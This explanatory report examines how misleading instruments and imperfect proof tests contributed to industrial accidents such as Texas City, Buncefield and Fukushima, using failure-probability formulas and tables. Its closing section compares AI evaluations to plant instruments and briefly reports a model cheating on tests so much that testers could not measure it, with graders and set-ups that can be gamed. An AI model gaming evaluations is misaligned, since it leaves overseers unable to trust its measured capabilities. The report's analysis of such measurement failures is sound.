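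When a safety case depends on a transmitter and an alarm, both should be on the list of critical equipment and tested regularly. Nobody added the level instruments to that list after the review or after the unit's 1993 hazard analysis, which also named them as a safeguard against overfilling. The engineers had relied on the instruments to dismiss the danger, so nobody had a strong reason to look after them.

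Another tower in the unit overfilled in 1994, which should have prompted the hazard analysis teams to reconsider the risk of overfilling. Teams revised the analysis in 1998 and 2003, but the 1998 revision did not address the 1994 releases. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that neither the original analysis nor the revisions identified that an overfilled tower could send liquid into the blowdown drum.

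### Audits that checked the paperwork

Audits are supposed to catch this kind of gap between a document and a plant, but the auditors at Buncefield checked only that safety systems existed. The COMAH Competent Authority found that they did not test how good the systems were or whether they worked.

British law required every site of Buncefield's class to produce a safety report, so having one was very weak evidence that a depot was safe. A contractor wrote the Buncefield report, the operating company's board never scrutinised it, and parts of it described what the company hoped to do. The board met twice a year and depended on the terminal manager for information about safety. The regulators thought such distant oversight produced "unjustified confidence".

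Total's head office had also given the depot a manual for preventing losses. The regulators thought that following it might well have prevented the accident. An auditor who checked only that the depot had the manual would have recorded a true and useful fact, but would not have learned whether staff followed it.

A narrow check could be mistaken for a broader one. Total's system for evaluating contractors' performance on site covered personal protection but not technical ability, yet it might have reassured anyone worried about the company that maintained the gauge and the switch. In 2004 an independent auditor had said that contract managers should be competent, with higher standards for riskier contracts, but the depot appears to have done little in response.

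The 2001 and 2004 process safety audits at Texas City had a similar weakness. Each time, auditors from other BP sites spent a week there, concentrated on management systems, and did not examine every part of the system in every unit. None of their findings named the unit with the tower.

Those audits still found many problems. In 2001 the auditors reported that 9 percent of the recommendations from hazard analyses were still open, some since 1993, and that many operating procedures were out of date. In 2004 they noted that the refinery had lacked engineering documents for many relief valves for about ten years, and that 20 percent of open safety actions were overdue. These findings were accurate, but managers did not act on them in time.

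## How can a silent failure be found before the device is needed?

Engineers look for silent failures in safety devices by running periodic proof tests. For example, a technician raises liquid to a high-level switch, or orders a shut-off valve to close, and checks that the device responds. If it does not, someone can repair it before an emergency.

Passing a test shows only that the device worked that day. It may fail the following week, and nobody will know until the next test. The protection depends on how often the device fails, how often people test it, and how many of its possible faults the test can reveal.

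### How often to test

Suppose that a device develops silent failures at a steady rate of λ a year and that technicians test it every T years. Just after a pass, the probability that it has failed is zero. After t years it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt while λt is small. The probability climbs in an almost straight line to λT, and the next test brings it back to zero. An emergency could come at any point in the interval, so what matters is the average along that line, which is half its highest value:

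average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2

"On demand" means when the plant needs the device. If the device fails silently once every 25 years on average (λ = 0.04 a year) and technicians test it once a year, its average probability of failure on demand is 0.04 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.02, or one emergency in 50. A tank that would otherwise overflow once in ten years would overflow once in 500.

Engineers grade safety devices by safety integrity level (SIL), and each level covers a tenfold range of this probability. *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from the control-system maker Yokogawa, lists SIL 1 as 0.1 down to 0.01 and SIL 2 as 0.01 down to 0.001. The device in the example falls within SIL 1.

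The failure rate is only an estimate when a plant is new, but test results can correct it. If the estimate is right, a company with 50 of these devices should find about two that have failed in each year's tests. If its technicians keep finding six, the true rate is nearer 0.12 per year and the average probability of failure is 0.06. They would have to test every four months to bring that probability back to 0.02. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), the guidance that followed Buncefield, tells companies to calculate the first test interval during design and then revise it from their own records.

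### Faults that the test cannot reveal

The formula λT ÷ 2 assumes a perfect test. In *Chapter 11. Imperfect Proof-Testing*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen say that such a test must reproduce the conditions of a real emergency, reveal every silent failure and cause no new ones, and that any repair must leave the device as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough.

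Proof-test coverage, C, is the share of possible silent failures that a given test can reveal. The other faults stay in the device until somebody replaces or fully overhauls it, after a service life of L years. They build up in the same way as the faults that the test reveals, but over L years instead of T:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ CλT ÷ 2 + (1 − C)λL ÷ 2

The table uses λ = 0.04 a year, yearly tests and a service life of ten years.

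| Coverage | From faults the test reveals | From faults it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| 70% | 0.014 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| 50% | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

At half coverage, the device is more than five times as likely to fail in an emergency as it would be with a perfect test, and it no longer qualifies for SIL 1. The straight-line approximation slightly overstates the total, but the exact figure of 0.103 is still too high for SIL 1. A tank that would overflow once in 500 years with a perfect test would overflow about once in 90 years at half coverage.

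Testing more often hardly helps. Monthly tests that reveal half of the faults lower the total only from 0.110 to 0.101, because nearly all of it comes from faults that these tests cannot reveal. Replacing the device after five years lowers the total to 0.06, and a yearly test that reveals 90 percent of the faults lowers it to 0.038.

The averages also don't show how the half-tested device's probability of failure rises over time. In the first year it is about 0.02, the same as for the fully tested device. By the tenth year it is nearly 0.2, even if the device has passed every test. Control Global's *SIS* notes that the service life should not run past the point where parts start to wear out, because the failure rate then rises and the formula underestimates the probability of failure.

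Coverage is harder to estimate than the failure rate because test records include only the faults that the tests reveal. Evidence about the missed faults has to come from elsewhere, such as taking old devices apart or investigating real emergencies in which they failed. Manufacturers may suggest a figure, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn in *Chapter 4. Testing and Maintenance* that a plant may need to check it against its own test conditions.

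Many calculations leave out test coverage. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, says engineers often misunderstand or overlook it. *Impact of proof test interval and coverage on probability of failure* criticises IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, for either ignoring imperfect tests or analysing them only in an elementary way. HSE told companies to test for every dangerous fault where practicable, but its worked example assumes 100 percent coverage. With invented failure rates and yearly tests, a sensor, a controller and a valve together have a probability of failure of 0.0038, which is within SIL 2. If the tests revealed only half the faults over a ten-year life, the probability would be about 5.5 times higher, or 0.02, and the system would drop to SIL 1.

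### When the test causes the failure

A test can also leave the device disabled, as could happen with the check lever at Buncefield. Suppose that a technician fails to restore the device properly after a fraction p of tests, and that it then stays disabled until the next one. With a perfect test in every other respect, the average becomes

average probability of failure on demand ≈ p + λT ÷ 2

Shortening the interval T between tests reduces the time a failure can go unnoticed, but not the probability p that a test itself leaves the device disabled. If p is 0.01, about one device in 100 is disabled at any time because of its last test, whether that test was last week or last year. More frequent testing therefore cannot bring the average fraction of disabled devices below roughly p.

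Very frequent testing can leave the plant less protected, because a device is often out of service during a test. The next table includes four hours of this downtime for each test.

| Test interval | Silent failures | Left disabled by the test | Out of service during the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.0305 |
| Monthly | 0.0017 | 0.0100 | 0.0055 | 0.0172 |
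| Weekly | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | 0.0238 | 0.0342 |

Weekly tests give less protection than yearly ones here, and the best interval is about eight weeks. A depot could avoid the time out of service by not filling the tank during the test, but p would remain.

HSE recommends a proof test both before and after any work on a safety device. The first test shows whether the device was working when the technician arrived, and recording that result is the only way to learn how often earlier work had left it disabled. The second test catches most mistakes made during a repair, but not a mistake in the last step of the test itself, such as leaving off a padlock. A second person has to check for that mistake after the technician has finished, or the designer has to make it impossible.

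### Testing the whole chain

Pressing the test button on a household smoke alarm shows that the battery and the horn work, but it may not show whether paint or dust is keeping smoke out of the sensor. Many industrial tests have the same limitation because they start partway along the chain of devices between the hazard and the response.

At Texas City, the blowdown drum that received liquid from the relief valves had a high-level alarm worked by a float. When liquid rose in the alarm's chamber, the float was supposed to rise with it and trip a switch. The refinery had classed this alarm as critical, and instrument technicians tested it every six months. They commonly did this by "rodding", or pushing the float up with a metal rod, and the alarm passed when the switch tripped.

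After the explosion, investigators found a hole in the float, which had filled with liquid. A float rises only if it weighs less than the liquid it displaces, so this one would have sunk or floated too low to trip the switch. The test missed the defect because the rod, rather than the liquid, pushed the float up. A float with a hole would have passed just as an intact one would, so the test gave no evidence about whether the float was intact (a likelihood ratio of 1).

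The hole probably predated the accident, because the liquid inside was a mixture of water, sediment and hydrocarbons that did not match what came out of the tower. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought that with a working alarm, the operators might have sounded the emergency alarm and some people nearby might have left.

The manufacturer's recommended test was to raise the liquid in the chamber, which would have tested the float as well as the switch. The technicians had no written procedure for this alarm, which was mislabelled in the refinery's database as a low-level alarm on a cooling tower. The written procedure for other high-level alarms in the unit was to "rod float to activate", so they were following normal practice at the site. Staff also steam-cleaned the alarm's connecting pipes every week because the alarm had a history of trouble, but cleaning the pipes could not reveal a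 hole in the float either.

Estimating the coverage of such a test requires knowing how common each type of fault is and how likely the test is to reveal it. Suppose that 40 percent of the silent failures in an alarm like this are in the float, and that rodding reveals none of those and 95 percent of the rest. The coverage is then (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 0.95) = 0.57. With the same failure rate and service life as before and tests every six months, the average probability of failure is about 0.09. A test that raised the liquid and revealed every silent failure would reduce this to 0.01. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the tests would be large with any plausible figures.

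HSE says that a proof test should, as far as is reasonably practicable, cover the whole chain, from real liquid touching the sensor to the valve closing or the pump stopping. If technicians have to test the chain in pieces, the pieces should overlap so that no part goes untested. For some sensors, HSE accepts a simulated test, but only if the company can show that nothing could stop real liquid from setting off the sensor, a condition that rodding would not have met.

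End-to-end tests are not always safe or affordable. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that nobody wants to start a fire on an offshore platform to test its fire detectors. Closing a large shut-off valve may stop production, and the shutdown and restart also carry risks, as at Texas City, where the tower overflowed during a startup.

One compromise for valves is the partial-stroke test, which closes a valve perhaps 15 percent of the way and then reopens it. This reveals a stuck valve without stopping the flow, but it doesn't show whether the valve can close completely or seal tightly. Rausand and Lundteigen give an example of a valve with one silent failure per million hours and partial tests every two months that reveal 80 percent of the faults. Adding these partial tests to a perfect yearly test would cut the average probability of failure from 0.0044 to 0.0015. A company could also use them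 to justify fewer full tests, which would save money but leave the valve no more reliable.

Even a full-stroke test misses some faults. Valve Magazine (2017) estimates that checking only that the valve moves fully detects about 70 percent of faults, or fewer if the valve has to seal tightly.

### Making failures visible without a test

Proof tests limit how long a silent failure can last, and a better design can reveal some failures immediately. Suppose a device fails at a rate of 0.04 a year. If the failures are silent and the device is tested yearly, they put it out of action 2 percent of the time. If each failure triggers an alarm and staff repair the device within eight hours, that falls to about 0.004 percent. If staff take a month to respond to the alarm, it is 0.3 percent.

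Some designs measure the result of a command instead of the command. A relief valve, for example, can have a sensor on its moving part or one that detects flow through the valve. After Three Mile Island, EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, evaluated microphone-like sensors mounted on the outside of the valve or the pipe beside it. Steam rushing through an open valve is far louder than the background noise when the valve is tightly shut. Such a sensor would have responded to the leak at Three Mile Island even with the valve's solenoid switched off.

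An alarm can also use a mass balance, which calculates the expected rise in level from the flow into the tank. The alarm sounds when the gauge reading differs from the expected level by more than a set amount. The petrol in Buncefield's Tank 912 was rising at about 1.1 metres an hour, so an alarm set at 10 centimetres would have sounded within six minutes of the gauge sticking, more than two hours before the overflow. The flow reading has to come from a separate meter, which the supervisors did not have for that pipeline. The comparison should also cover only a short recent period, because over an eight-hour delivery a meter that was wrong by 1 percent could cause a difference of nearly 9 centimetres even if the gauge was working.

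For overfill protection, HSE prefers sensors that give a continuous reading to switches that only trip at a set level. A continuous reading changes whenever the tank fills or empties, so each delivery partially tests the sensor. HSE also suggests an alarm for any discrepancy between the protective sensor and the ordinary gauge.

A second instrument helps most when it works on a different physical principle. If two of the yearly tested devices in the earlier examples failed independently, both would be dead about 0.05 percent of the time. If one silent failure in ten disabled both at once, that figure would rise to 0.24 percent. Identical instruments are likely to share such faults. At Texas City, a second displacer at the same height with the same calibration would have given the same false reading, but a pressure sensor at the base or a radar gauge, which times an echo from the liquid's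 surface, would not have.

Different instruments can still share a careless contractor, a bad procedure or a controller. In HSE's worked example, adding a second sensor and a second valve cut the probability of failure from 0.0038 to 0.0011, and about two thirds of the remaining probability came from the controller that both sensors used.

Engineers can also design equipment so that its most likely failures put the plant into a safe state, which makes those failures visible. A spring can close a valve that loses its power or air supply, so a cut cable stops the flow. A level switch can carry a current continuously while the level is normal, so a broken wire sets off the alarm just as a high level would.

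The protection covers only the failures the designer had in mind. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was meant to close when its power went off, but it stuck open. The safe position can also depend on the danger, since a relief valve has to open to protect a reactor from too much pressure but has to close to keep the coolant in.

### What regulators and standards required afterwards

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear regulators' action plan called on every plant with an operating licence, and every applicant for one, to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room, according to NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. Federal regulations now include a paragraph headed "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position", according to NRC's *References and Guidance*. The misleading lamp at Three Mile Island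 had indicated valve position only indirectly.

Nearby paragraphs in the same regulation cover other gaps the accident exposed, including how to detect that the core is not getting enough cooling and how to tell whether emergency water is reaching the steam generators. Another covers the display of safety equipment that is bypassed or out of action. Such a display can reveal a disabled device before the next proof test.

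The NRC also required that block valves be able to close against a stuck-open relief valve. A block valve had finally stopped the leak at Three Mile Island. EPRI tested the relief valves extensively, but NRC's *PORV and Block Valve Reliability* records that EPRI had done only limited testing of block valves by the time the NRC assessed the issue.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised the reliance on operators at Texas City. It cited an industry ranking that puts written procedures last among safeguards because they depend on people making correct and timely decisions, sometimes while tired or under stress. The tower had no automatic shutdown for a high liquid level, though an American instrument society had suggested in 1985 that controls should reduce and then stop the feed when a tower's level was too high. For towers where an overflow could be severe, the Board favoured extra level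 instruments and a highly reliable automatic system separate from the normal controls.

After Buncefield, the Major Incident Investigation Board made 25 recommendations on the design and operation of fuel depots. The Process Safety Leadership Group, which brought together industry, trade unions and regulators, turned them into the detailed guidance that HSE published in 2009. Several correspond closely to what had gone wrong:

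- Large petrol tanks should have an overfill prevention system of at least SIL 1, physically and electrically separate from the gauge.
- The depot receiving the fuel should be able to stop the flow itself, without relying on anyone at another site.
- Operators should not use the high-level alarm to decide when to stop a normal filling.
- Depots should have a manual way to stop a transfer, and should test it periodically.
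- Companies should keep records of fuel movements and of how the protection performed for at least a year.

The guidance applied to tanks with walls over 5 metres high that filled at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. Companies had six months to compare their tanks with the guidance and nine months to agree improvements with the regulators.

The Board had called for automatic systems. The Leadership Group softened this slightly, saying that systems should "preferably be automatic" and allowing alternatives at existing tanks where an independent automatic system would create more serious risks elsewhere. A company that relied on an operator to respond had to show that he could do so reliably and in time. In the guidance's examples, an automatic system needs two minutes to stop the flow, so its trip point can be 8 centimetres below the level at which the tank would overfill, while people need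 ten minutes and therefore a gap of 40 centimetres.

HSE assessed these systems against the 2004 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, which was updated in 2016. The standard covers the whole life of a system, from choosing the SIL to testing and modification. It does not apply to systems that reduce a risk by less than a factor of ten, so it would exclude the half-tested device in the earlier example. HSE still expects companies to maintain such systems well.

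The American counterpart for tanks is API 2350, from the American Petroleum Institute. API (2020) published the current fifth edition in September 2020, with more emphasis on alarm reaction times and management systems. Emerson, which sells tank gauges, says that successive editions incorporated lessons from Buncefield and that the standard requires category 3 tanks to have an automatic gauge and at least one independent overfill prevention system.

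API 2350 allows more reliance on human action than the Buncefield Board wanted. It permits manual systems, in which a person closes the valve, as well as automatic ones, and its annex on proof testing is not mandatory. E2G's *Prevention of Overfill for Atmospheric Storage Tanks* explains that API 2350 requires compliance with IEC 61511 only if the company chooses an automatic safety system. A depot could therefore comply with API 2350 and still depend on someone noticing an alarm.

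### What the protection costs

Every automatic shutdown system will sometimes stop a plant that is running normally. Suppose a device fails silently at a rate of 0.04 a year and is tested yearly, and a fail-safe design turns three quarters of those failures into shutdowns. The device's average probability of failure on demand drops from 0.02 to 0.005, but a depot with 20 tanks, each with one such device, gets a needless shutdown about every 20 months. That trade is usually worthwhile, but closing a valve suddenly can send a damaging pressure surge back along a pipeline, so designers may have to make the valve close slowly and set the trip point lower.

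Extra sensors can reduce either silent failures or false trips, depending on how engineers combine them. The table assumes that faults are independent, sensors are tested yearly, and each sensor gives one false signal every ten years, which staff correct quickly.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Two sensors, either of which can stop the flow | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
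| Three sensors, two of which must agree | 0.0016 | Close to 0 |

The third arrangement is a compromise that requires an extra sensor on every tank. All three sensors need testing, and a tester could leave something disabled after any of those tests.

False trips also tempt people to override the protection. A forgotten override disables the protection, as the lowered lever did at Buncefield. HSE says staff should not use overrides while a tank is filling. If they have to, an authorised person should sign for the override, it should have a time limit and set off an alarm, and each shift should tell the next about it.

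More alarms can make each one less useful. Suppose a depot fits discrepancy alarms to 20 tanks, each alarm goes off falsely once a month, and one gauge a year really sticks. Only one alarm in 241 would be genuine, and staff would soon learn to reset them without checking. A wider threshold would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to catch a stuck gauge. At Buncefield, even a threshold of half a metre would have given about two hours' warning.

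Alarms also depend on a person to observe, diagnose, plan and act. HSE does not let companies claim a probability of failure below 0.1 for an ordinary alarm that has not gone through the full IEC 61511 assessment, however reliable the sensor is. Connecting the sensor to a valve can overcome this limit because the response no longer depends on a person.

Instruments need maintenance for the life of the plant. Texas City's computer system for managing repairs could have produced reports on instruments that kept failing, but the refinery had not set it up to do so. The system also let staff close a job without confirming that anyone had done the work. Adding more instruments would have created more repair jobs that could be closed this way.

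Old equipment adds further to the cost. The Leadership Group reviewed companies' assessments of remotely operated shut-off valves and found that some simply asserted that the valves were not reasonably practicable. The careful assessments supported fitting a remotely operated valve where a tank had only manual ones. Where a tank already had a powered valve that would not close by itself if the power failed, they found that replacing it was not reasonably practicable, but that companies should protect its cables from fire and test it rigorously.

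## Did the same failures recur at other plants?

Instruments misled operators at an oil refinery in Wales in 1994 and a nuclear power station in Japan in 2011, and probably at a fuel depot in Puerto Rico in 2009. The Welsh accident came eleven years before Texas City and Buncefield, and the Puerto Rico accident came less than four years after Buncefield.

### A shut valve shown as open

An explosion occurred at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven on 24 July 1994. Pumps had kept feeding liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system indicated that the valve was open.

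This is the reverse of Three Mile Island, where the crew thought an open valve was closed. The display may have shown only the command sent to the valve, as the lamp at Three Mile Island did, or it may have shown the reading of a faulty position sensor. Fitting a sensor to the valve would fix only the first problem. Detecting a faulty sensor requires a test that moves the valve and compares its real position with the display. The Health and Safety Executive blamed inadequate maintenance of plant and instrumentation, which fits either explanation, since neglect can make a valve stick or a sensor misreport.

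Operators could have caught the error by comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it. The control panel made this difficult because its graphics gave no overview of the process. The large number of alarms also made the operators' response less effective. Texas City's control room had a similar weakness in 2005, with the flows into and out of the tower on separate screens.

The valve was only one of the causes. The refinery had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

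### An hour's error at Caribbean Petroleum

On the night of 22 October 2009, a tanker ship was pumping petrol into Caribbean Petroleum's depot at Bayamón, Puerto Rico. One of the receiving tanks, Tank 409, could hold 5 million gallons. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015) describes how operators tracked the petrol level in the tank.

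A float on a metal tape measured the petrol level in Tank 409, and a gauge on the side of the tank displayed it. A transmitter card was supposed to send this reading to a computer, which would also have calculated how fast the tank was filling. The card had been out of service since the week before, and maintenance staff were waiting for parts. An operator therefore read the gauge by flashlight every hour and passed the figure to his supervisor, who worked out by hand when the tank would be full.

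At 10 p.m. the operators fully opened the valve to Tank 409, and the supervisor estimated that it would be full at 1 a.m. After the 11 p.m. reading he recalculated and got the same time. At midnight the operator set out for his next reading and met a cloud of petrol vapour, which ignited at 12:23 a.m. Investigators calculated that the tank had begun overflowing 26 minutes before the ignition, at about 11:57 p.m.

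As a precaution, the crew usually went to a tank 10 to 30 minutes before it was due to fill. If they had followed the supervisor's estimate, they would have arrived at 12:30 a.m. at the earliest, seven minutes after the vapour ignited.

Nobody established why the estimate was wrong. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed three likely contributors:

- The gauge, or the float and tape inside the tank, gave a false level.
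- The flow from the ship varied, and the depot had no meter to show it.
- The tank's internal floating roof failed. The explosion destroyed the roof, so investigators could not check.

The supervisor's two estimates may indicate what went wrong, if he assumed the same flow rate for both. If the gauge had frozen, the tank would have seemed no fuller at 11 p.m. than at 10 p.m., and his second estimate would have been about 2 a.m. If the gauge had been right and the petrol had been arriving faster than he assumed, the second estimate would have been earlier than the first, at about 12:30 a.m. A gauge that rose normally but read too low, or an error in the table that converted height to volume, would have given 1 a.m. both times. At the investigators' estimated flow of 10,500 barrels an hour, the error would have been about 11,000 barrels, or more than five feet of petrol. The supervisor's times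 were probably rough, so this is suggestive at best.

A false record of a valve's position helped the petrol spread. The wall around Tank 409, meant to contain spills, had a drain valve for rainwater. That day's inspection log recorded the valve as closed, but investigators found it open. Petrol had run through it to a pond in the part of the site where the vapour ignited. Operators usually checked the drain valves by looking at them as they drove past, but they could only tell whether this type of valve was open by turning it.

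Tank 409 had neither of the known safeguards against overfilling, an independent high-level alarm and an automatic shut-off. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Approves Final Investigation Report and Video from 2009 Explosion and Fire*, investigator Vidisha Parasram said that extra layers of protection like these would most likely have prevented the release. A 2006 U.S. Department of Energy assessment estimated that a level sensor with an alarm would cost $4,000 to $5,000 a tank, and a fully automatic shut-off $12,000 to $18,000. The explosion damaged about 300 homes and businesses, and 17 of the depot's 48 tanks burned.

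Parasram's conclusion holds only if somebody would have kept the alarm working. That is doubtful because the depot took weeks to replace faulty transmitters, and an untested alarm could have ended up as useless as the switch at Buncefield.

American rules did not require the alarm. The federal rules on oil spills required only one layer of protection against overfilling. The Environmental Protection Agency had exempted petrol from its programme for preventing chemical accidents because it believed that petrol vapour cloud explosions posed no significant threat to the public. It did so even though a petrol tank had overflowed at a terminal in Newark, New Jersey, in 1983, and the resulting vapour cloud had exploded, killing one person and injuring 24.

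### How evaporation raised the Fukushima reading

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out the power supplies at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station in Japan. That night, the water-level gauge on the Unit 1 reactor indicated that water covered the fuel, but the fuel was almost certainly exposed.

The gauge compared the pressures of two columns of water. One column stood in a pipe called the reference leg, which left the reactor vessel about 5 metres above the top of the fuel. This pipe was meant to stay full, so that its water always stood at the same height. The other pipe, the variable leg, joined the vessel lower down and carried the pressure of the water inside. Steam pressed equally on both columns, so its effect cancelled out:

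pressure difference = ρ × g × (height of reference column − height of water in the reactor)

Here ρ and g are density and gravity, as in the Texas City formula, with the density treated as the same in both columns. The less water there was in the reactor, the larger the difference. The gauge worked backwards from it:

indicated level = height of a full reference column − pressure difference ÷ (ρ × g)

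The second formula is right only while the reference leg is full. If the leg loses x metres of water, the pressure difference shrinks and the indicated level rises by x metres.

For example, if a full reference column reaches 5 metres above the top of the fuel and the water in the reactor is 3 metres below it, the columns differ by 8 metres and the gauge correctly reads −3, measured from the top of the fuel. If 4 metres of water then evaporate from the reference column, the difference falls to 4 metres and the gauge reads +1. It shows a metre of water above the fuel when the top 3 metres of the fuel are bare.

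TEPCO, which ran the plant, found two contradictions in the records from Unit 1. When the water gauge came back into use at 21:30 on 11 March, it read 0.45 metres above the top of the fuel, but TEPCO's computer simulation indicated that the water had already dropped to the bottom of the fuel. The reading then rose, although nobody was injecting water. The table also gives TEPCO's explanation of the later readings.

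| Time | Reading relative to the top of the fuel | Probable state of the pipes |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30, 11 March | 0.45 m above | The reference leg had lost some of its water |
| 00:30 to about 06:00, 12 March | 1.3 m above | The reference leg had dried out as far as the containment wall; the variable leg was almost full |
| From about 12:00, 12 March | 1.7 m below | The variable leg had dried out too |

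The reading levelled off twice because of where the pipes ran. Inside the containment vessel, the structure around the reactor, heat evaporated the water in the pipes. Outside it the pipes were cooler and kept their water, so the reference column could drop only to where its pipe passed through the containment wall. By then the water in the reactor was below the variable leg's connection and no longer affected the gauge. The reading finally fell by 3 metres during the morning because the variable leg was losing water, although it looked as if the reactor was.

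Nobody saw inside the pipes during the accident, so this is a reconstruction. It is convincing because it accounts for both levels at which the reading settled and for a rise that no change in the reactor could explain. The fuel was nearly 4 metres long, so the error at 21:30 must have been over 4 metres if the simulation was right. *Development of Water Level Gage Drift Recovery System*, a later engineering paper, also puts the drift at more than 4 metres.

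In May 2011, TEPCO estimated that almost all the fuel had melted and fallen to the bottom of the vessel roughly 15 hours after the earthquake (Power Magazine, *TEPCO*). That would have been at about 6 a.m. on 12 March, when the gauge had been showing water 1.3 metres above the fuel for more than five hours.

The estimate followed a check of the gauge on 10 and 11 May. TEPCO's *Correction of water level indicator (Fuel area)* (2011) records that the instrument itself had not drifted significantly. A temporary pressure sensor went off its scale, and the company inferred that the water was more than 5 metres below the top of the fuel. The gauge would therefore have passed a test of its electronics alone while reading several metres too high. Such a test would have had the same weakness as the rod test at Texas City.

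A second gauge of the same design would have been exposed to the same heat. *Development of Water Level Gage Drift Recovery System* proposes refilling the reference leg during an accident, which removes the cause of the error but adds another system that must work in a damaged plant. The crew could also have noticed that the level reading was rising with no water going in, though this is far easier to see in a later analysis than in a blacked-out control room.

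### What a collection of accidents can prove

These six accidents were selected because they involved false readings, so they cannot show what share of industrial accidents begin this way. Plants can also have the same kind of disaster without a misleading gauge. At Newark in 1983, staff had last checked the level in the tank about 24 hours before they began filling it. At Jaipur, in India, a vapour explosion killed 11 people in October 2009 after a delivery line leaked for 75 minutes, though no tank had overflowed.

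The published record is also a poor guide to how dangerous a failure is. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a study by Chang and colleagues (2006) of 242 storage tank accidents reported around the world between 1960 and 2003. It found 15 overfills, of which 87 percent led to a fire and explosion. Caribbean Petroleum's own records list eight overfills between 1992 and 1999. If each had carried an 87 percent chance of fire, the probability of getting through all eight without one would have been

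(1 − 0.87)⁸ = about 0.00000008

or less than one in ten million. The Board's account mentions no fires in those years. The likely explanation is that overfills reach the published record mainly when they catch fire, while one that ends with a puddle stays in the depot's files.

Failures that people catch leave even less of a record. The day before the explosion at Bayamón, the operators noticed that the gauge on another tank, 504, had stuck, and closed the tank's valve. The stuck gauge appears in an official report only because Tank 409 overflowed that night.

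To work out how much a wrong gauge adds to the risk, we need to know how often gauges are wrong when nothing happens. Suppose depots fill tanks a million times, five of the fillings end in disaster, and investigators find a wrong gauge in four of the five. The investigators don't know what share of the uneventful fillings also had a wrong gauge. The table shows how much riskier a wrong gauge makes a filling for different values of that share.

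| Fillings with a wrong gauge | Disasters among them | Disasters among the rest | Risk with a wrong gauge compared with a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 | About 4,000 times as high |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1 | 36 times as high |
| 800,000 | 4 | 1 | The same |

The last row is an absurd description of real depots, but nothing in the five accident reports rules it out. We reject it because we know how the equipment works. At Buncefield, for example, investigators could trace each step from the stuck gauge to the alarms that never sounded to the overflow, and a correct reading would have interrupted that sequence.

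Accident investigations are best at tracing mechanisms. A single well-documented case can also refute a claim that something cannot happen, or is too unlikely to plan for. The Newark explosion, for example, was enough to cast doubt on the exemption for petrol, however often such explosions happen.

The gauges at Texas City and Fukushima had different designs and owners and measured different liquids, but both gave believable readings after the conditions assumed in their calibration no longer held. That makes it hard to dismiss either failure as the quirk of one badly kept instrument. However, the two cases do not show how often such readings occur, so a company cannot use them to decide whether to spend its next $15,000 on a shut-off system or on better lighting.

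To work out a failure rate, companies need records from ordinary days, such as the results of routine tests and repairs. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board complained that the lack of a comprehensive public database made it difficult to analyse trends in overfills. The Board found 16 American cases of overfills and vapour cloud explosions at petroleum bulk stations and terminals, of which the United States had 4,810 in 2007. Those two figures do not give a failure rate, because nobody counted the fillings or the faults that staff caught in time.

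Caribbean Petroleum's last delivery shows what such a count might find. Of the five tanks due to receive petrol, one had a stuck gauge and two had transmitters that were sending nothing to the computer. Three out of five is alarming, but the depot was badly maintained, and investigators examined it because it had exploded. Counting the same faults at depots that never had an accident would show how unusual that proportion was.

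## What does an AI evaluation measure, and when has it misread?

An AI evaluation is meant to measure a property that nobody can observe directly, such as a model's ability to do AI research without human help. The score is a proxy for that property and, as with a plant instrument, a fault anywhere between the property and the score can make the reading wrong.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared one set of results to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between AI evaluations and industrial plant instruments. The comparison in this report is therefore only an argument, and its strength depends on how well the instrument and the evaluation match in each case.

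### From a property to a claim

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, tries to measure how close those models are to automating AI research. The worry is that a model that could do this would advance AI faster than people could make it safe.

METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. Testers time skilled people on software tasks of different lengths, give the same tasks to the model, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

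| Link in the chain | In METR's evaluation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Ability to automate AI research | Nobody can observe it directly |
| Definition | Length of software task that the model completes half the time | Research may need other abilities |
| Tasks | Software problems that take people from minutes to many hours | They may be unlike real work, or too easy |
| Test conditions | The model's instructions, tools and computer | A poor set-up may hold the model back, or give it access that nobody intended |
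| Grader | The program, model or person that turns output into a score | It may fail correct work or pass bad work |
| Score | 2 hours 42 minutes | A few tasks may decide it |
| Claim | The model is a low-risk improvement on earlier ones | The score may not support it |

METR based the claim on the score, on its earlier finding that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous, and on its judgement that nothing important had changed in how OpenAI built or trained the new model.

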